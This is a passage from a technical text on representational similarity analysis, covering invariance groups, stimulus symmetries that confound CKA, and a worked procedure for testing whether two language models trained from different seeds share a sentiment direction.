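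The three measures ranked the representations similarly, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Without the untrained controls and other reference points, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91. The choice of inputs mattered more for the size of the effect. The researchers estimated that pretrained speech models outperformed simple spectral features by 0.0545. When they used only five vowel categories drawn at random from the 28 English ones, the estimates from two such draws differed by 0.146 on average.

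Five categories provide only ten distances, which makes the scores unstable. With 14 categories, the rankings of the 27 representations from two random picks correlated at 0.93. The reference also covers only one property of speech, and a model could represent vowels well without reproducing that plane. No choice of invariance group corrects for an unrepresentative set of inputs.

### Symmetries in the stimuli

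All the groups discussed so far transform the activation space. A symmetry of the stimuli instead changes which input goes with which row. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that such a symmetry can make networks that compute the same function look different.

In the simplest example, four ReLU neurons encode a direction in the plane. The neurons' weight vectors point 90 degrees apart, and an offset sets where the first one points. Subtracting the responses of opposite neurons recovers the direction exactly, whatever the offset. If all directions are equally common and equally important, no offset is better than another, so two training runs can end with different offsets.

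The four inputs in this example point right, up, left and down. With an offset of 0, each input activates one neuron, and the four activation vectors are perpendicular. With an offset of 45 degrees, each input activates two neurons at 0.71, and the activation vectors of neighbouring inputs have a scalar product of 0.5. Linear CKA between the two networks is 0.82. No invertible linear map turns one network's activations into the other's, because the vectors for right and left have the same sum as those for up and down at 45 degrees, while the four vectors are linearly independent at 0 degrees.

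Shifting the inputs is a better way to fix the mismatch than allowing a wider, nonlinear class, which a researcher who took these networks to be alike might think necessary. A shift works better because the second network responds to each direction as the first responds to that direction turned by 45 degrees. But the researcher has to know this symmetry in advance.

The effect shrinks when more neurons of the same tuning width cover the circle evenly. The largest change in the cosine between two inputs falls from 0.5 with four neurons to 0.10 with eight and 0.02 with 16. But training can bring the effect back. With noisy gradient descent, 15 neurons lined up along four directions, and a penalty on activity silenced all but four neurons.

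Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 autoencoders, which are networks that reconstruct their input, on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. CKA between two networks fell as their offsets moved apart (r = −0.91), while reconstruction error had no clear relation to the offset (r = 0.03). The offset is irrelevant only for tasks that treat every rotation alike. If upright characters matter more than tilted ones, for example, a difference in offset is a real difference between the networks. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* proposes a direct measure of how many input changes two networks both ignore.

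### An order of decisions

Systems known to be alike are thus one of several sources of evidence. The steps below combine these sources, starting with the decisions that limit the others.

1. State the claim, including the object it concerns (single neurons, directions, subspaces or distances).
2. Name the reading point.
3. List the symmetries to ignore, from the architecture and from the stimuli.
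4. Name the readout, and say whether large readout weights count as a cost.
5. Decide how much low-variance directions should count.
6. Check that the inputs outnumber the neurons by a wide margin.
7. Report scores under at least two groups, each with a ceiling and a chance level.

### One concept in two language models

Suppose two language models have the same architecture, with RMSNorm and a residual stream of 768 coordinates, and differ only in their random seeds. Do their residual streams share a representation of sentiment (whether a sentence is positive or negative)?

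Saying that two models share a sentiment direction could mean only that a probe can read sentiment from both. A stronger claim is that a map relating their two streams in general also carries one model's sentiment direction to the other's. For this claim, the direction is the difference in mean activation between positive and negative sentences, because the same map applies directly to that difference but not to probe weights.

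A model and a copy of it with a randomly rotated residual stream are known to be alike because they compute the same function, so the whole procedure should give the pair a perfect score. Models trained from different seeds cannot be used this way here, because we are trying to find out whether they are alike.

The layer and token position at which representations are read should be chosen in advance, for example the last token of each sentence after block 6 of 12, because taking the best of all 144 pairs of layers would inflate the result. Khaous and Wisniewski found that reporting each model at its best layer accounted for 46% of the margin in their comparisons.

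Under RMSNorm, rotating or uniformly scaling the residual stream preserves the function the model computes, so the raw cosine between the two sentiment directions is meaningless. Unrelated directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.04. Sentiment has no symmetry like that of the rotated characters, because swapping positive and negative changes the meaning.

Later layers read the stream through linear maps. If weight decay penalizes large weights, rotations with uniform scaling are the natural main invariance group, and invertible linear maps are the natural second one.

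The start token's huge coordinates could dominate the fit, so it is better to leave that token out. The best-fitting rotation mostly matches high-variance directions and may map a low-variance sentiment direction almost arbitrarily, so it helps to report the share of variance along the sentiment direction. Deleting that direction from each model and measuring the change in output would show whether the model uses it.

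The number of inputs matters because a rotation of 768 coordinates has 294,528 free parameters and a general linear map has 589,824. If the fit uses 20,000 ordinary sentences, unrelated layers should have a CCA score of about 0.04. The sentiment sentences should be separate from these, so that the map is not fitted to them.

The sentiment direction is an estimate. Suppose its true length is 3, activations vary around their means with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, and there are 500 sentences of each kind. The noise in the estimate then has a squared length of about 3.1, compared with 9 for the true direction, and two independent estimates from one model have a cosine of only about 0.75. With 5,000 sentences of each kind, the cosine rises to 0.97. This same-model cosine is the ceiling for the comparison, provided that each model's direction comes from its own set of sentences.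 Directions for unrelated concepts, such as tense, give the chance level.

We can compare two transformation groups by fitting the best rotation with uniform scaling from one model to the other, then the best linear map. For each map, we compute the cosine between the transferred direction and the other model's own direction.

| Cosine after rotation and scaling | Cosine after a linear map | What it supports |
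|---|---|---|
| near the ceiling | near the ceiling | the sentiment directions correspond without any stretching |
| low | near the ceiling | they correspond only if some directions stretch |
| low | low | no linear counterpart at this layer, or a poor fit |
| near the ceiling | low | the linear map has overfitted and needs more inputs |

Yamins and Nayebi expect the choice of measure to matter less for networks trained on hard tasks, and the two columns would show whether that holds here. A result might read: "After block 6, a rotation fitted to 20,000 ordinary sentences maps model A's sentiment direction to a direction with cosine 0.70 to model B's. The ceiling is 0.75, and five unrelated concepts reach at most 0.10." This result would cover one concept, one layer and one pair of models. Training models from ten seeds would give 45 pairs and show whether the match is typical.
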